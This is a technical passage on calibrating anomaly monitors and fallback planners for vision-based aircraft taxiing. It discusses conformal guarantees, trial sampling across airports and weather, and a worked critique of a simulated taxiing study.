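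Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over simulated aircraft. In the simulation, an aircraft's properties determine how the manoeuvre unfolds, so a monitor with a 5% miss rate would fail to warn for the same 5% of dangerous aircraft every time their pilots repeated the manoeuvre. A vision system would need an even stronger assumption, because its simulator would have to reproduce the errors that real images cause. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the runway detectors that worked on one tool's pictures failed on another's.

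### Credit for experience in the old context

A team moving a system to a new context often has a long record of safe operation in the old one. Ignoring that record seems wasteful, but counting it in full would assume that the move makes no difference. Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, which lets the team give the record partial weight. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, and nobody can justify every detail of one. In the conservative version, assessors state a few specific beliefs, and the calculation uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs is least favourable to the safety claim.

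*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and continues into summer in the same city. In this invented example, 14% of driving scenarios are adverse in winter and 9% in summer. The assessors are 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. They want to claim that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000.

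After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, and with no winter record, the method gives 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding a record of 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. In this calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios have about the same effect as 120 summer ones. Further winter scenarios add less and less confidence, because doubt remains about whether summer really is no worse than winter.

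Most of the confidence comes from the assessors' starting beliefs, so the result is only as good as the evidence behind their initial 80%. Treated as an acceptance trial, 200 runs without a failure would give only 18% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

The example is also favourable because the car moves to easier conditions. For the American runway model in Europe, the team would have to defend the belief that the model will perform no worse with unfamiliar markings, which would be difficult before any trials. The belief that the model will perform no worse would be easier to defend for a move between two airports with the same markings and similar weather.

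*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to self-driving cars that have had a few failures, and shows how an uninformed attempt at a conservative assessment can go wrong. Bishop and colleagues proposed "confidence bootstrapping", which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarizes. The operator releases the system in stages, with little exposure at first, and uses each period of safe operation to support the next stage. This lowers the number of trials needed before release by moving part of the testing into service, where other people share the risk.

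### Failure rates too low to test

Civil aviation often requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't establish such rates for software. They also rejected the idea of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates. That calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently, and checking that they do would take as much testing as checking the whole system.

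Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about one half. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do at least as well as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

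Supporters of calibration can reply that a team using a monitor only has to show that the monitor catches 95% of faults, which is much easier than showing that faults almost never happen. If the model has a fault in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 5% of those, an undetected fault occurs in one run out of 2,000. This multiplication doesn't rely on the independence assumption that Butler and Finelli objected to, because the team measures the miss rate on the faults themselves.

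At a rate of one fault per 100 runs, calibration takes almost as many runs as a direct test. Collecting 59 faults takes about 5,900 runs, while showing directly that undetected faults occur in fewer than one run out of 2,000 would take about 6,000 clean runs. Calibration needs far fewer runs if the team can collect its faults in deliberately difficult conditions, or if it accepts an average guarantee, which takes about 1,900 runs. Any 59 faults also give a usable threshold, whereas one undetected fault would spoil the direct test.

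The advantage disappears for very low rates. If faults occur in 1% of runs and the target is one undetected fault in a billion runs, the monitor could miss only one fault in ten million, and calibrating it with 95% confidence would take about 30 million recorded faults.

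## Collecting trials that represent deployment

The trial counts in the previous section are right only if each run is drawn independently from the operations that will follow. This is rarely true of test campaigns, because a team usually travels to a few airports, stays for several days and makes many runs at each with the same markings, terrain and lighting.

### One run, one score

A run counts as one trial, however many frames it contains. Sinha and colleagues take one score from each faulty run, at the first moment when the model's error exceeds the bound, because the alarm has to sound by then to protect the aircraft. The limit on misses therefore applies to whole runs, however often the monitor checks the score during each one.

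Counting frames instead can hide a missed fault. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, and a fault lasts ten seconds in one run and half a second in another. The first run then has 100 faulty frames and the second has 5. A monitor that catches all of the long fault and none of the short one detects 95% of the faulty frames but only half of the faults.

### Runs that share an airport

Survey statisticians measure the cost of grouped data with the design effect. If a team makes *m* runs at each airport, and the outcomes of runs at the same airport have a correlation of ρ, then

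design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry about as much information. For 100 runs at four airports with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8, so the 100 runs carry about as much information as 17 independent runs.

Even a correlation of 0.2 can come from large differences between airports. For example, if the model fails in 40% of runs at one airport in six and in 4% of runs at the others, the average is 10% and the correlation between faults is 0.2. Four airports chosen at random then have a 48% chance of including none of the difficult ones. In that case, the team would record faults in about 4% of its runs, and more runs at the same four airports would only make it more confident in the wrong figure.

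| Airports | Runs at each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 17 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 56 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 83 |

The formula applies to the uncertainty of an average, such as the fault rate. An alarm threshold depends on the lowest few fault scores, so the loss for a threshold may be larger or smaller than the formula predicts. The correlation is hard to estimate from four airports, and a team may get a better estimate from its records in the old context.

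The loss arises because four airports represent many others. If the aircraft will use only those four, and the team draws its runs at random from the planned operations there, the 100 runs count as 100 independent runs. Runs on the same day share weather, just as runs at the same airport share markings, so the team should also spread its runs over many days.

### Airports that nobody has visited

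A claim about new airports depends mainly on how many airports the team visited. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, studied data that come in groups, such as several measurements on each of many patients. Their simplest method uses only one randomly chosen observation from each group. If the groups are random draws from one population, these observations are exchangeable with an observation from a new group, so the usual argument about ranks applies.

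Suppose a team visits nine airports, chosen at random from a long list, and makes 20 taxi runs at each. If it picks one run per airport, the largest of the nine centreline errors covers a run at a tenth airport with probability 90%. The other 171 runs don't raise that probability. A 95% guarantee requires 19 airports. With four airports, the guarantee can't exceed 80%, even with 1,000 runs at each.

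Ignoring 171 runs wastes data, and a different random pick would give a different margin. Dunn and colleagues therefore also tried repeating the random pick many times and combining the results. Their proof for this version guarantees only 80% coverage when the team aims for 90%, though in practice coverage is close to 90%.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that uses every run without this loss. The method gives each airport the same total weight, split evenly among its runs, and reserves one more equal share for the new airport, whose errors could be arbitrarily large. With nine airports and 20 runs at each, an 80% margin is the 160th-smallest of the 180 errors, and a 90% margin is the largest. The method is therefore cautious when there are few airports.

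These guarantees concern a single run at a new airport, but an operator that opens a new route will make hundreds of runs there. If the airport is difficult, the margin may fail in most of them. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a margin that, with a stated probability, covers a stated share of all the runs at the new site.

For a model that is already trained, the team finds the margin that each visited airport would need to cover 90% of its own runs, then ranks these margins. Suppose the nine airports need 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.5 metres. With a margin of 2.5 metres, there is a 90% probability that at least 90% of the runs at a tenth airport will stay within it. If the team accepts a probability of 80%, the margin falls by more than half, to 1.2 metres, because it no longer has to cover the one airport that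 needs 2.5 metres.

Duchi and colleagues' experiments show how little extra data from the same sites can help. They predicted dopamine concentrations from the current through laboratory electrodes, with about 20,000 readings from each. Using five electrodes to build the intervals gave them about 100,000 readings, but when they asked for a probability above about 67%, the interval still covered the entire possible range, from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar, because there were only five electrodes.

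A few labelled runs at the new airport can reduce the margin. The team takes the same small number of runs from every airport and uses one of the largest errors among them as that airport's scale. It divides each airport's margin by its scale, ranks the ratios, and multiplies the chosen one by the new airport's scale. If the chosen ratio is 1.5 and the new airport's scale is 0.6 metres, the margin is 0.9 metres instead of 2.5 metres. Mallick and colleagues also use early observations from the new group, some to adjust the prediction and the rest to help calibrate it.

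Group sizes are a further problem for alarm thresholds. Dunn and colleagues fix the size of each group in advance, and Mallick and colleagues assume that a group's size is unrelated to how the group behaves. A team can meet both conditions for runs by making 20 at every airport, but not for faults, because difficult airports produce more of them. In the example where one airport in six is difficult, the difficult airports produce two thirds of all faults. If the team picked one fault from each airport, only about a sixth of the picks would come from difficult airports. If faults there tend to have low scores, the monitor will then miss more faults than the calculation suggests.

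The team could instead limit the share of runs that contain an undetected fault. Every run then counts, with or without a fault, and the team controls how many runs take place at each airport. But this is a weaker claim. Trials at 19 airports can support a limit of 5% of runs, and if faults occur in 10% of runs, a monitor that misses half of them would meet that limit. For most teams, it is more realistic to release the system only at airports where they have held trials.

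### Choosing the conditions

A random draw from expected operations is the easiest design to defend. The team draws flights at random from the operator's schedule for a year and makes a run at each flight's airport, date and hour. Rain and low sun then appear about as often as they will in service. This works only if the team carries out the runs it has drawn. If the crew postpones every foggy run that the operator would have flown, the calibration set will contain no fog.

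Most randomly drawn trials fall in easy conditions. The team can give difficult conditions a higher chance of selection and correct for this afterwards. Wieczorek (2023), in *Design-based conformal prediction*, shows that the average guarantee still holds if the runs are independent draws, the team knows every selection probability, and each run is weighted in inverse proportion to its probability. Suppose snow affects 10% of operations, but the team gives each trial a 50% chance of being snowy. A snowy run then gets a weight of 0.2 (10% / 50%) and a dry run a weight of 1.8 (90% / 50%). These weights are correct only if the 10% is, and in a new context that figure is often an estimate from climate records.

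The weighted guarantee is still an average over conditions. If every snowy run has a larger error than every dry one, a 90% margin can cover all the dry runs and hardly any of the snowy ones.

For stratified samples, in which the team fixes the number of runs in each condition, Wieczorek's approach avoids this by calibrating each condition separately. The guarantee then applies to snowy runs and dry runs individually. However, each condition needs its own full set of faults, so four conditions with 19 faults each require 76. The monitor must also be able to identify the current condition. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the weighted approach to samples drawn within strata and within selected clusters, under simplified versions of real survey designs.

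Reweighting trials after collecting them is less reliable. Suppose the team finds that only 10% of its runs took place at night, compared with 30% of planned operations, and triples the weight of the night runs. These weights depend on which runs the team happened to collect, and Wieczorek notes that the exact guarantee no longer follows. The correction may still improve the estimate, but the team should report the result as approximate.

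A crew can also stage conditions by flooding a runway with hoses, putting a filter over the lens or laying out a white cross, but these runs have no selection probability that relates them to later operation. In the earlier example, 24 faults gave a threshold at the second-lowest score and a miss rate of 8%. If 12 of those faults were staged and these all scored higher than the natural ones, the threshold would be the second-lowest of only 12 natural scores, and the miss rate for natural faults would be 2/13, or 15%.

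Staged runs are still the only practical way to test some rare dangers. The team can leave them out of the ranking and report each result separately. If the monitor misses a staged fault, the team can lower the threshold to catch it, because a lower threshold never causes more misses. The team should never raise the threshold because of staged faults.

### How the controller changes the data

Trials steered by a careful human pilot would never record a fault that builds up when the automatic controller is steering. The pilot keeps the aircraft close to the centreline, so the camera captures the runway only from there. The controller follows the model's estimates, so a wrong estimate moves the aircraft off the line. The camera then captures the runway from an unusual position, and the next estimate may be worse.

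Sinha and colleagues treat the controller as one of the factors that determine the distribution of the trials. In their bound, changing the controller can raise the miss rate, just as a change in weather can. The team should run the trials with the release version of the controller and with the same taxi speed and error bound as in deployment.

Changing only the alarm threshold does not create this problem in their design, because the aircraft steers the same way until the alarm sounds. But changing an error margin that the controller uses for planning can create it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that plans its path around a pedestrian and keeps a margin around the pedestrian's predicted position. If recorded runs show that a smaller margin is enough, the car drives closer. The pedestrian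 then reacts differently, and the old recordings no longer describe the pedestrian's behaviour.

Their solution is to reduce the margin gradually. The team starts with a margin, *r*, that is large enough to be safe. It drives with this margin, records how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths, and computes the margin, *q*, that the recordings support. Before using *q*, it adds an allowance for how much the pedestrians' behaviour could change in response to the new driving. It then plans with the new margin, collects new data and repeats the process. When *q* is smaller than *r*, their simpler formula is

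new margin = (*q* + κ*r*) / (1 + κ)

where κ is an upper limit on how much the pedestrians' deviations can change for each metre of change in the margin. In a simulation with drones, the margin started at 8 metres, the first runs supported 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update it was about 1 metre.

In a simulation of the car and pedestrian, the researchers wanted the pedestrian to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. When they left out the allowance and switched straight to *q* after each round, the share fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the margin stopped changing. With the allowance, it stayed on target. In the drone simulation, leaving out the allowance caused no collisions. The researchers attribute this to the other drones' behaviour changing little, because they had been trained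 to avoid collisions.

The method needs a lot of data, using 1,000 runs per round for the car and 200 for the drones. The proof that the margin settles requires κ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover the drone simulation, even though the margin did settle there. In taxiing, the camera's view depends on how the aircraft moves, although the runway doesn't react to the aircraft. A trustworthy κ would be hard to find for a vision model, because its errors can jump after a small change in the picture. A taxiing team can still work in the same order, beginning with cautious driving, relaxing it in small steps, and collecting new trials after each step.

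### Recording the truth safely

Each trial needs an independent measurement to compare with the model's estimate. For taxiing, surveyors can map the centreline, and a satellite receiver with corrections from a nearby base station can locate the aircraft to within a few centimetres. Landing trials need surveyed runway corners, since public databases can be metres off. They also need accurate clocks, because a small timing difference between the camera and the receiver can look like a large model error. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second moves seven metres in a tenth of a second.

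A second sensor is useful only if it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the camera. Another camera may also be wrong in fog, and people who label the first camera's images may not be able to see the runway either.

The most harmful labelling mistakes are overlooked faults with low scores. In the example with 24 faults, the three lowest fault scores were 0.31, 0.38 and 0.44, and the threshold was 0.38. If a labeller overlooks the fault that scored 0.31, the threshold rises to 0.44 and the miss rate rises from 8% to 12%, above the 10% target. If the labeller instead records a good run with a score of 0.05 as a fault, the threshold falls to 0.31, which causes more false alarms but no extra misses. Labellers should therefore work without seeing the scores, and a second person should check a sample of the runs marked as good.

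Keeping the trials safe can also distort the data. If a safety pilot takes over at an error of one metre, the team can't tell whether the error would have passed the 1.5-metre bound. Dropping such runs removes some of the hardest cases. In Sinha and colleagues' procedure, the fallback starts as soon as the measured error passes the bound, and under their assumptions this keeps the aircraft within its limits throughout the trials. A safety pilot will sometimes take over earlier. The team can compute the threshold twice, once counting these runs as faults and once not, and use the lower value.

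The pilot can also steer while the model runs in the background. Such runs are a safe way to find software bugs and large errors, but the team should use them for tuning, not calibration, because the release controller isn't steering.

Wieczorek recommends dividing the data between tuning and calibration the same way the team sampled it. If the team chose airports first and wants to make a claim about new ones, it should assign whole airports to tuning or calibration. With 24 airports, it could use five for tuning and keep 19 for calibration, the number a 95% guarantee requires. If the team drew runs directly from the schedule of a fixed list of airports and makes no claim beyond that list, it can divide the data by run. Picking a score takes far less data than training a model, so most of the runs can go to calibration.

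### A trial protocol for the runway system

This protocol is for a taxiing system that will operate at 20 European airports. It assumes that a pilot study found faults in about 10% of runs.

1. Write down the claim before the trials begin: at these 20 airports, in the year after the trials, the monitor will miss at most 5% of faults, with 95% confidence. Define a fault as a centreline error above 1.5 metres.
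2. Freeze the model, controller, taxi speed, fallback and camera position. If any of them changes later, start the calibration again.
3. Draw 800 runs at random from a full year's schedule. Assign 80 at random to tuning and 720 to calibration. At the assumed fault rate, 720 runs have about a 95% chance of producing the 59 faults that the claim needs.
4. Survey the centrelines. Before each day's runs, check the satellite receiver at a known point and compare its clock with the camera's.
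5. Make each run in any weather in which the operator would fly. Record every cancellation and its reason.
6. Let the automatic controller steer. Set the brakes to engage when the measured error passes 1.5 metres, and keep a safety pilot ready to take over. Record every takeover.
7. Complete the year even if the 59th fault comes early. Stopping in May would leave out the summer and autumn.
8. Test closed-runway crosses, flooded markings and a dirty lens in separate staged runs, and keep these runs out of the ranking.
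9. Have two people check every recorded fault and a random sample of the fault-free runs, without seeing the anomaly scores.
10. Choose the anomaly score using only the 80 tuning runs, then open the calibration data. Set the threshold at the lowest fault score if there are 59 to 92 faults, or at the second-lowest if there are 93 to 123. With fewer than 59, report the lower confidence that the data support.
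11. Lower the threshold if the takeovers or staged runs give a reason to, but don't raise it.
12. Release the system only at the 20 airports. To add another, draw new trials from a schedule that includes it.

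## A worked case: a taxiing aircraft in changing weather

In their 2023 study, Sinha and colleagues carried out a small calibration from start to finish on an aircraft taxiing along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They chose an error bound, built a controller around it, ran 100 trials, set a threshold and counted the misses and false alarms in 900 further runs. They also published their simulation software, so other teams can test their own models and controllers on the same task.

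### The simulated runs

The aircraft taxis at about 5 metres per second and has to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. Its position and heading come only from the camera, while internal sensors always measure its speed correctly.

The vision model shrinks each picture to 256 by 128 grey pixels and passes it through a small four-layer network. The researchers trained it on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and found that more complex networks performed only slightly better on those images. An autoencoder trained on the same data produces the anomaly score.

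Every run starts in clear weather and has a two-thirds chance of staying clear. Otherwise the simulator picks one of seven conditions at random: darkness, motion blur, image noise, rain, rain with blur, snow on the ground, or falling snow with snow on the ground. It also picks a severity, from 1 (a slight change) to 5 (almost no visibility), and a starting time between 13 and 19 seconds into the run. The condition then worsens steadily for five seconds until it reaches that severity.

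In each of 20 demonstration runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, the model's estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

The researchers defined a fault as an error of more than 1.3 metres in position or 7 degrees in heading. A larger bound means fewer faults and less frequent braking, but the controller has to leave more room for error in ordinary driving, so the aircraft can use less of the runway.

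### A way to stop without the camera

Once the vision model fails, the aircraft can no longer determine its position on the runway, so the fallback has to end in a situation that stays safe without that information. Sinha and colleagues call the collection of such situations a recovery set. A vehicle in the set stays there if it follows a fixed rule that uses only the reliable sensors, despite wind or other disturbances within a stated limit. For the aircraft, the recovery set is every stopped position on the runway, and the rule is to keep the brakes on.

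The aircraft also has to be able to reach the recovery set. At every time step, which is one second here, the controller makes two plans:

1. The normal plan follows the centreline using the model's estimates.
2. The fallback plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the reliable sensors. It has to work for every true position within the error bound.

Both plans must begin with the same action, which the controller carries out before planning again. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the controller switches to the rest of the fallback plan from the previous step. That plan was made before the alarm, so the faulty picture did not affect it.

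The proof that a fallback is always available is by induction. If the controller has a valid fallback plan at one step and no fault has occurred, the rest of that plan, followed by the rule for staying in the recovery set, is a valid fallback plan at the next step. So if the controller has a valid plan at the first step, it has one at every later step until the alarm.

Two simulated drones show what happens without this planning. Both have a perfect monitor, so the examples test only the planner. The first drone uses vision to land. Its position estimates are normally within a few centimetres of the truth, but when the vision fails they become random numbers between −10 and 10 metres. In a flight where the vision failed after 1.5 seconds, the drone crashed with a planner that always used the estimates. With the fallback-ready planner, it stopped landing and climbed away, which is safe without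 a position estimate because there are no obstacles overhead.

The second drone has to fly over a road two metres wide. If it loses its vision, it must land, but not on the road. One planner looked for a fallback only after the vision had failed, when the drone could no longer avoid landing on the road. The fallback-ready planner first made sure the drone could still land on the near side, which made it slow down and descend as it approached. The drone crossed only after the planner had found a route from which it could land on the far side. Slower flight is a drawback of this method that the false alarm rate doesn't measure, because the drone slows down even when there is no alarm.

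Suppose the taxiing aircraft brakes steadily and stops in five seconds, covering 12.5 metres. If its true heading differs from the estimate by 7 degrees, it drifts 1.5 metres sideways while braking. With the 1.3-metre position error, it could stop 2.8 metres to the side of its planned stopping point, so the controller has to keep it well inside the six-metre limit and can use less of the runway.

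The formal method is more cautious still, because it allows for a new estimation error at every step to guarantee that the next step will also have a valid plan. With a bound of 1.3 metres, this widens the range of possible positions by 2.6 metres on each side per step, and after two steps the range is wider than the runway. No plan over the study's five-second horizon could meet that condition. Yet the researchers saw no such problem in their simulations, where they also started the fallback whenever the planner found no valid plan.

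The taxiing controller must therefore have used a looser method. For vehicles with complicated dynamics, Sinha and colleagues propose checking each plan against a random sample of errors and disturbances instead of all of them, and they presumably did so here. If so, the proof doesn't strictly cover the aircraft's braking, and the evidence that braking keeps it on the runway comes from the test runs.

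### Only the first fault matters

Luo and colleagues' ranking rule limits the miss rate for a single decision, but a monitor on a taxiing aircraft makes a new decision at every step. Sinha and colleagues therefore calibrate on the score at each run's first fault. Before that fault, every estimate is within the bound the planner can handle, so an alarm at or before the fault is early enough.

A new run also has only one first fault, and the score at that moment is a single number that the rule can rank among the recorded ones. If it passes the threshold, the alarm sounds in time. If the alarm has already sounded, there is no miss either. The usual limit on the miss rate, ε + 1/(*M* + 1) for *M* recorded faults and a chosen level ε, therefore applies to the whole run. (A sentence after this result in the paper mistakenly gives the same expression as the minimum probability of a timely warning.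 The formula itself means that the probability of a warning is at least one minus that amount, or 95% for a 5% limit.)

Checking at every step can't add misses, but it gives each run many chances for a false alarm, and the method sets no limit on false alarms.

The planner and the monitor together give a guarantee for the whole run. If no fault occurs, normal control keeps the aircraft on the runway. If the monitor catches the first fault, the fallback does. The aircraft can leave the runway only after a missed fault, so

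P(the aircraft stays within its limits throughout the run) ≥ 1 − ε − 1/(*M* + 1)

This form of the guarantee, without the penalty for mismatched faults, assumes the same environments and controller in the trials and in operation.

The formula is conservative because it assumes every run has a fault. If bad weather is the only cause of faults, at most a third of the runs have one. A 10% limit on the miss rate then means an undetected fault in at most 3.3% of runs.

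### A gap in the proof

In the published proof, the researchers divide faults by whether an alarm sounded earlier in the run. They concentrate on runs with no earlier alarm and assume that scores at the first fault have the same distribution in these runs as in the calibration runs. They state that this is true whenever the environment and controller are unchanged. It is not true in general, because runs with no earlier alarm are those whose scores stayed low until the fault, so their scores at the fault will tend to be low too.

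Suppose 100 runs would have a fault if no alarm stopped them. In 50, fog thickens slowly, and the score passes the threshold and triggers an alarm before the fault. In the other 50, the fault comes suddenly, and in five of these the score at the fault is below the threshold. In calibration runs, only the true error triggers the fallback, so both kinds of fault occur and 5% of faults score below the threshold. Among the runs without an earlier alarm, 5 out of 50 faults do, or 10%, but the proof treats the two percentages as equal.

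Comparing two imagined versions of each new run, with the same weather, wind and image noise, restores the guarantee. The monitor is active in one version, while in the other only the true error triggers the fallback, as in the calibration runs. The controller steers identically in both until the first alarm or the first fault.

If the monitor misses the fault, no alarm has sounded up to that moment, so the two versions are still identical and the second has the same fault with the same low score. Misses therefore can't be more frequent than low-scoring faults in the second version. Because that version comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, the ranking argument applies to it directly, and the limit on runs that end off the runway still holds.

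The comparison only partly restores the limit on the miss rate, because an early alarm can prevent a fault from happening. In the example, suppose the 50 aircraft that brake in thickening fog stop before the model makes a large error. If those 50 prevented faults count as caught, the monitor misses 5 faults out of 100. If only faults that happened count, it misses the same 5 out of 50, which is twice the limit.

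An operator that checks the monitor in service could therefore find a miss rate above the limit if it counts only the faults in its records, even though the system is working as designed. It is safer to check the share of all runs that contain an undetected fault.

### Results

The simulator drew the weather for the 900 test runs from the same mix as for the 100 calibration runs. Sinha and colleagues tried a range of limits on the miss rate, and the measured miss rate stayed below each limit. The false alarm rate was near zero for limits as low as 5%.

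At a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. The researchers replayed the runs in which the monitor had stopped the aircraft, this time without the fallback, and the aircraft left the runway in more than 80% of them.

Up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary even though the false alarm rate was near zero, because a fault is an error in the estimate, and not every such error takes an aircraft off the runway. An error of 1.4 metres that lasts a second or two may do no harm when there are six metres on each side. Most of the unnecessary stops must have been responses to real but harmless faults like this. The researchers suggest that future monitors should react only to errors that lead to failures. They also note that their system can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so even a passing shower would leave the aircraft stopped on the runway.

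The near-zero false alarm rate is also partly due to the design of the test. Most of the fault-free runs took place in clear weather, like the training images, so the autoencoder mainly had to distinguish clear pictures from spoiled ones. The result may not hold at an unfamiliar airport.

### How many faults set the threshold

The paper reports 100 calibration runs but not how many of them had faults, and the guarantee depends on that number. Each run had a one-in-three chance of bad weather, so about 33 runs would be expected to have it, with a likely range of about 24 to 43. Some of those runs probably had no fault, because the mildest conditions changed the image only slightly.

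The trials must also have produced at least 20 recorded faults. With fewer, the ranking rule can meet a 5% limit only by sounding the alarm every time, but at that limit the aircraft hardly ever braked when there was no fault. The threshold was therefore set using between 20 and about 40 faults, and 33 is a generous guess.

With 20 or 33 faults, the rule sets the threshold for a 5% limit at the lowest recorded score, so a single run determines it. Averaged over possible sets of trials, the miss rate is 4.8% with 20 faults and 2.9% with 33. But a particular set of trials has a 36% chance of giving a monitor with a true miss rate above 5% with 20 faults, and an 18% chance with 33. The study used one set of 100 calibration runs. A different set could have given a monitor that exceeded the limit, and that would not have contradicted the theorem.

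To test a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, the researchers would have to repeat the calibration with many sets, as Luo and colleagues did with their 100 random splits. In a simulator, this would take only computing time.

The test runs are better evidence than the theorem about the one monitor that the researchers built. If all 900 runs used the 10% setting and the aircraft never left the runway, the true rate of leaving it is below about 0.33% with 95% confidence, whereas the theorem guarantees only that it is at most 10%. Testing gives this tighter limit because 900 runs are easy to do in simulation, though they would be hard to do with a real aircraft.

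The published results combine all seven weather conditions, and the figures for some conditions could be much worse than the average. The 33 runs amount to fewer than five per condition. If each condition produced the same number of faults, a monitor could miss 70% of the faults in one condition, catch all the others, and still have an overall miss rate of 10%. Motion blur could plausibly be such a condition, because it removes the fine detail that is hardest for an autoencoder to rebuild and so might lower the score just when the model is failing.

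### What the simulator supplied

Because the calibration and test runs came from the same simulated mix, the study met the theorem's main condition by design. A team at a real airport would have to sample carefully to meet it, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work. The simulated change was only from clear mornings to bad weather, so the experiment didn't involve a second region either.

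The simulated weather also built up gradually, which gave the monitor time to react. A condition that develops over five seconds can raise the score before the error becomes large, but a splash of mud on the lens could cause a large error from one picture to the next. The guarantee would cover sudden faults if the trials included them in the right proportion, but these trials included only gradual ones.

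Starting each run in clear weather also matters because the theorem assumes that the first picture doesn't trigger the alarm and that a valid fallback plan exists at the start. If a foreign airport looks strange from the first picture, the aircraft may brake before it has moved, which is safe but prevents the flight.

Braking could differ on a real runway, because snow that obscures the camera's view also makes the surface slippery and could lengthen the stopping distance. The planner can allow for this only if its designers include slippery surfaces among the disturbances that every fallback plan must withstand.

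### Later tests with real robots and aircraft

Some of the same researchers later tested fallback planning on a physical drone in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024). A fast monitor first checks whether the scene resembles the drone's earlier flights. If it doesn't, a second monitor, a language model, determines whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to use.

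The language model's delay creates a problem that the taxiing study didn't have. The 2023 planner needs an immediate answer, because its fallback plan is certain to work only if the vehicle starts it at once. In the new simulations, the language model could take 1.5 seconds, during which a drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers almost four metres. The 2024 planner keeps a set of fallback plans feasible throughout that time, usually by slowing the vehicle.

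In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the language model's chosen place of safety every time with the new planner, 23% of the time with the 2023 planner, and 15% of the time with a planner that looked for a route only after detecting danger. These results show how much a safety claim can depend on response time. They don't contradict the 2023 proof, which assumes no response delay. An aircraft whose alarm software takes two seconds to process a picture would have the same difficulty as the drone.

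The physical drone had to land on a red box surrounded by objects such as a football and a drill. If something made the landing unsafe, such as another drone already on the box, it could land on a blue box or hover in a holding area. The onboard computer took about 0.08 seconds on average to detect objects, check for anomalies and plan. When the remote language models reasoned step by step, GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 3 seconds and GPT-4 took about 19 seconds.

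This work doesn't test the guarantee on missed faults. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold at a percentile of the scores from normal operation, which at best limits false alarms. They leave formal limits on either kind of error to future work. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) also deals with fallback planning and includes hardware experiments with a drone and ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

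In an unrelated project, a real aircraft has also taxied automatically. Boeing (2025) describes tests of a single-engine Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California. Engineers digitized taxi instructions and sent them to the aircraft, where the pilots either followed them by hand or let the automatic system steer. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the experimental taxi system uses machine learning and that the demonstrations are part of a joint project with EASA on requirements for safety-related artificial intelligence.

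The pilots supervised the Caravan throughout, so they could take over if the system made a mistake. Boeing gives no miss rate or false alarm rate for the tests. It plans more laboratory work and field demonstrations before a possible trial on a commercial jet.

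## Handling differences between the trials and deployment

In the taxiing study, one simulator supplied the weather for both the calibration runs and the test runs, so the two matched. An airline cannot ensure such a match, because its routes, weather and software change after the trials. It needs to know which of these changes would undermine its safety claim and how to detect them.

### What the claim assumes

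Suppose the airline claims that its monitor misses at most 5% of faults and that the aircraft stays safe when the alarm sounds. That claim depends on six assumptions.

| Assumption | What breaks it | How the break shows |
|---|---|---|
| Operations have the same mix of environments as the trials | New routes, an unusual winter | Anomaly scores and alarm rates drift from their trial values |
| The same controller steers | A software update, a higher taxi speed | The logs contain positions and speeds that never occurred in the trials |
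| The truth data were correct | Survey errors, clocks that disagree, overlooked faults | A repeat survey or a second labeller contradicts the records |
| The fault definition covers real harm | Errors below the bound that still cause damage | Incidents in runs without a recorded fault |
| The fallback works | Worn brakes, ice, traffic behind the aircraft | Incidents after a timely alarm |
| Nothing changes after the trials | A retrained model, a new camera, a scratched lens | Scores jump on a date that matches a maintenance record |

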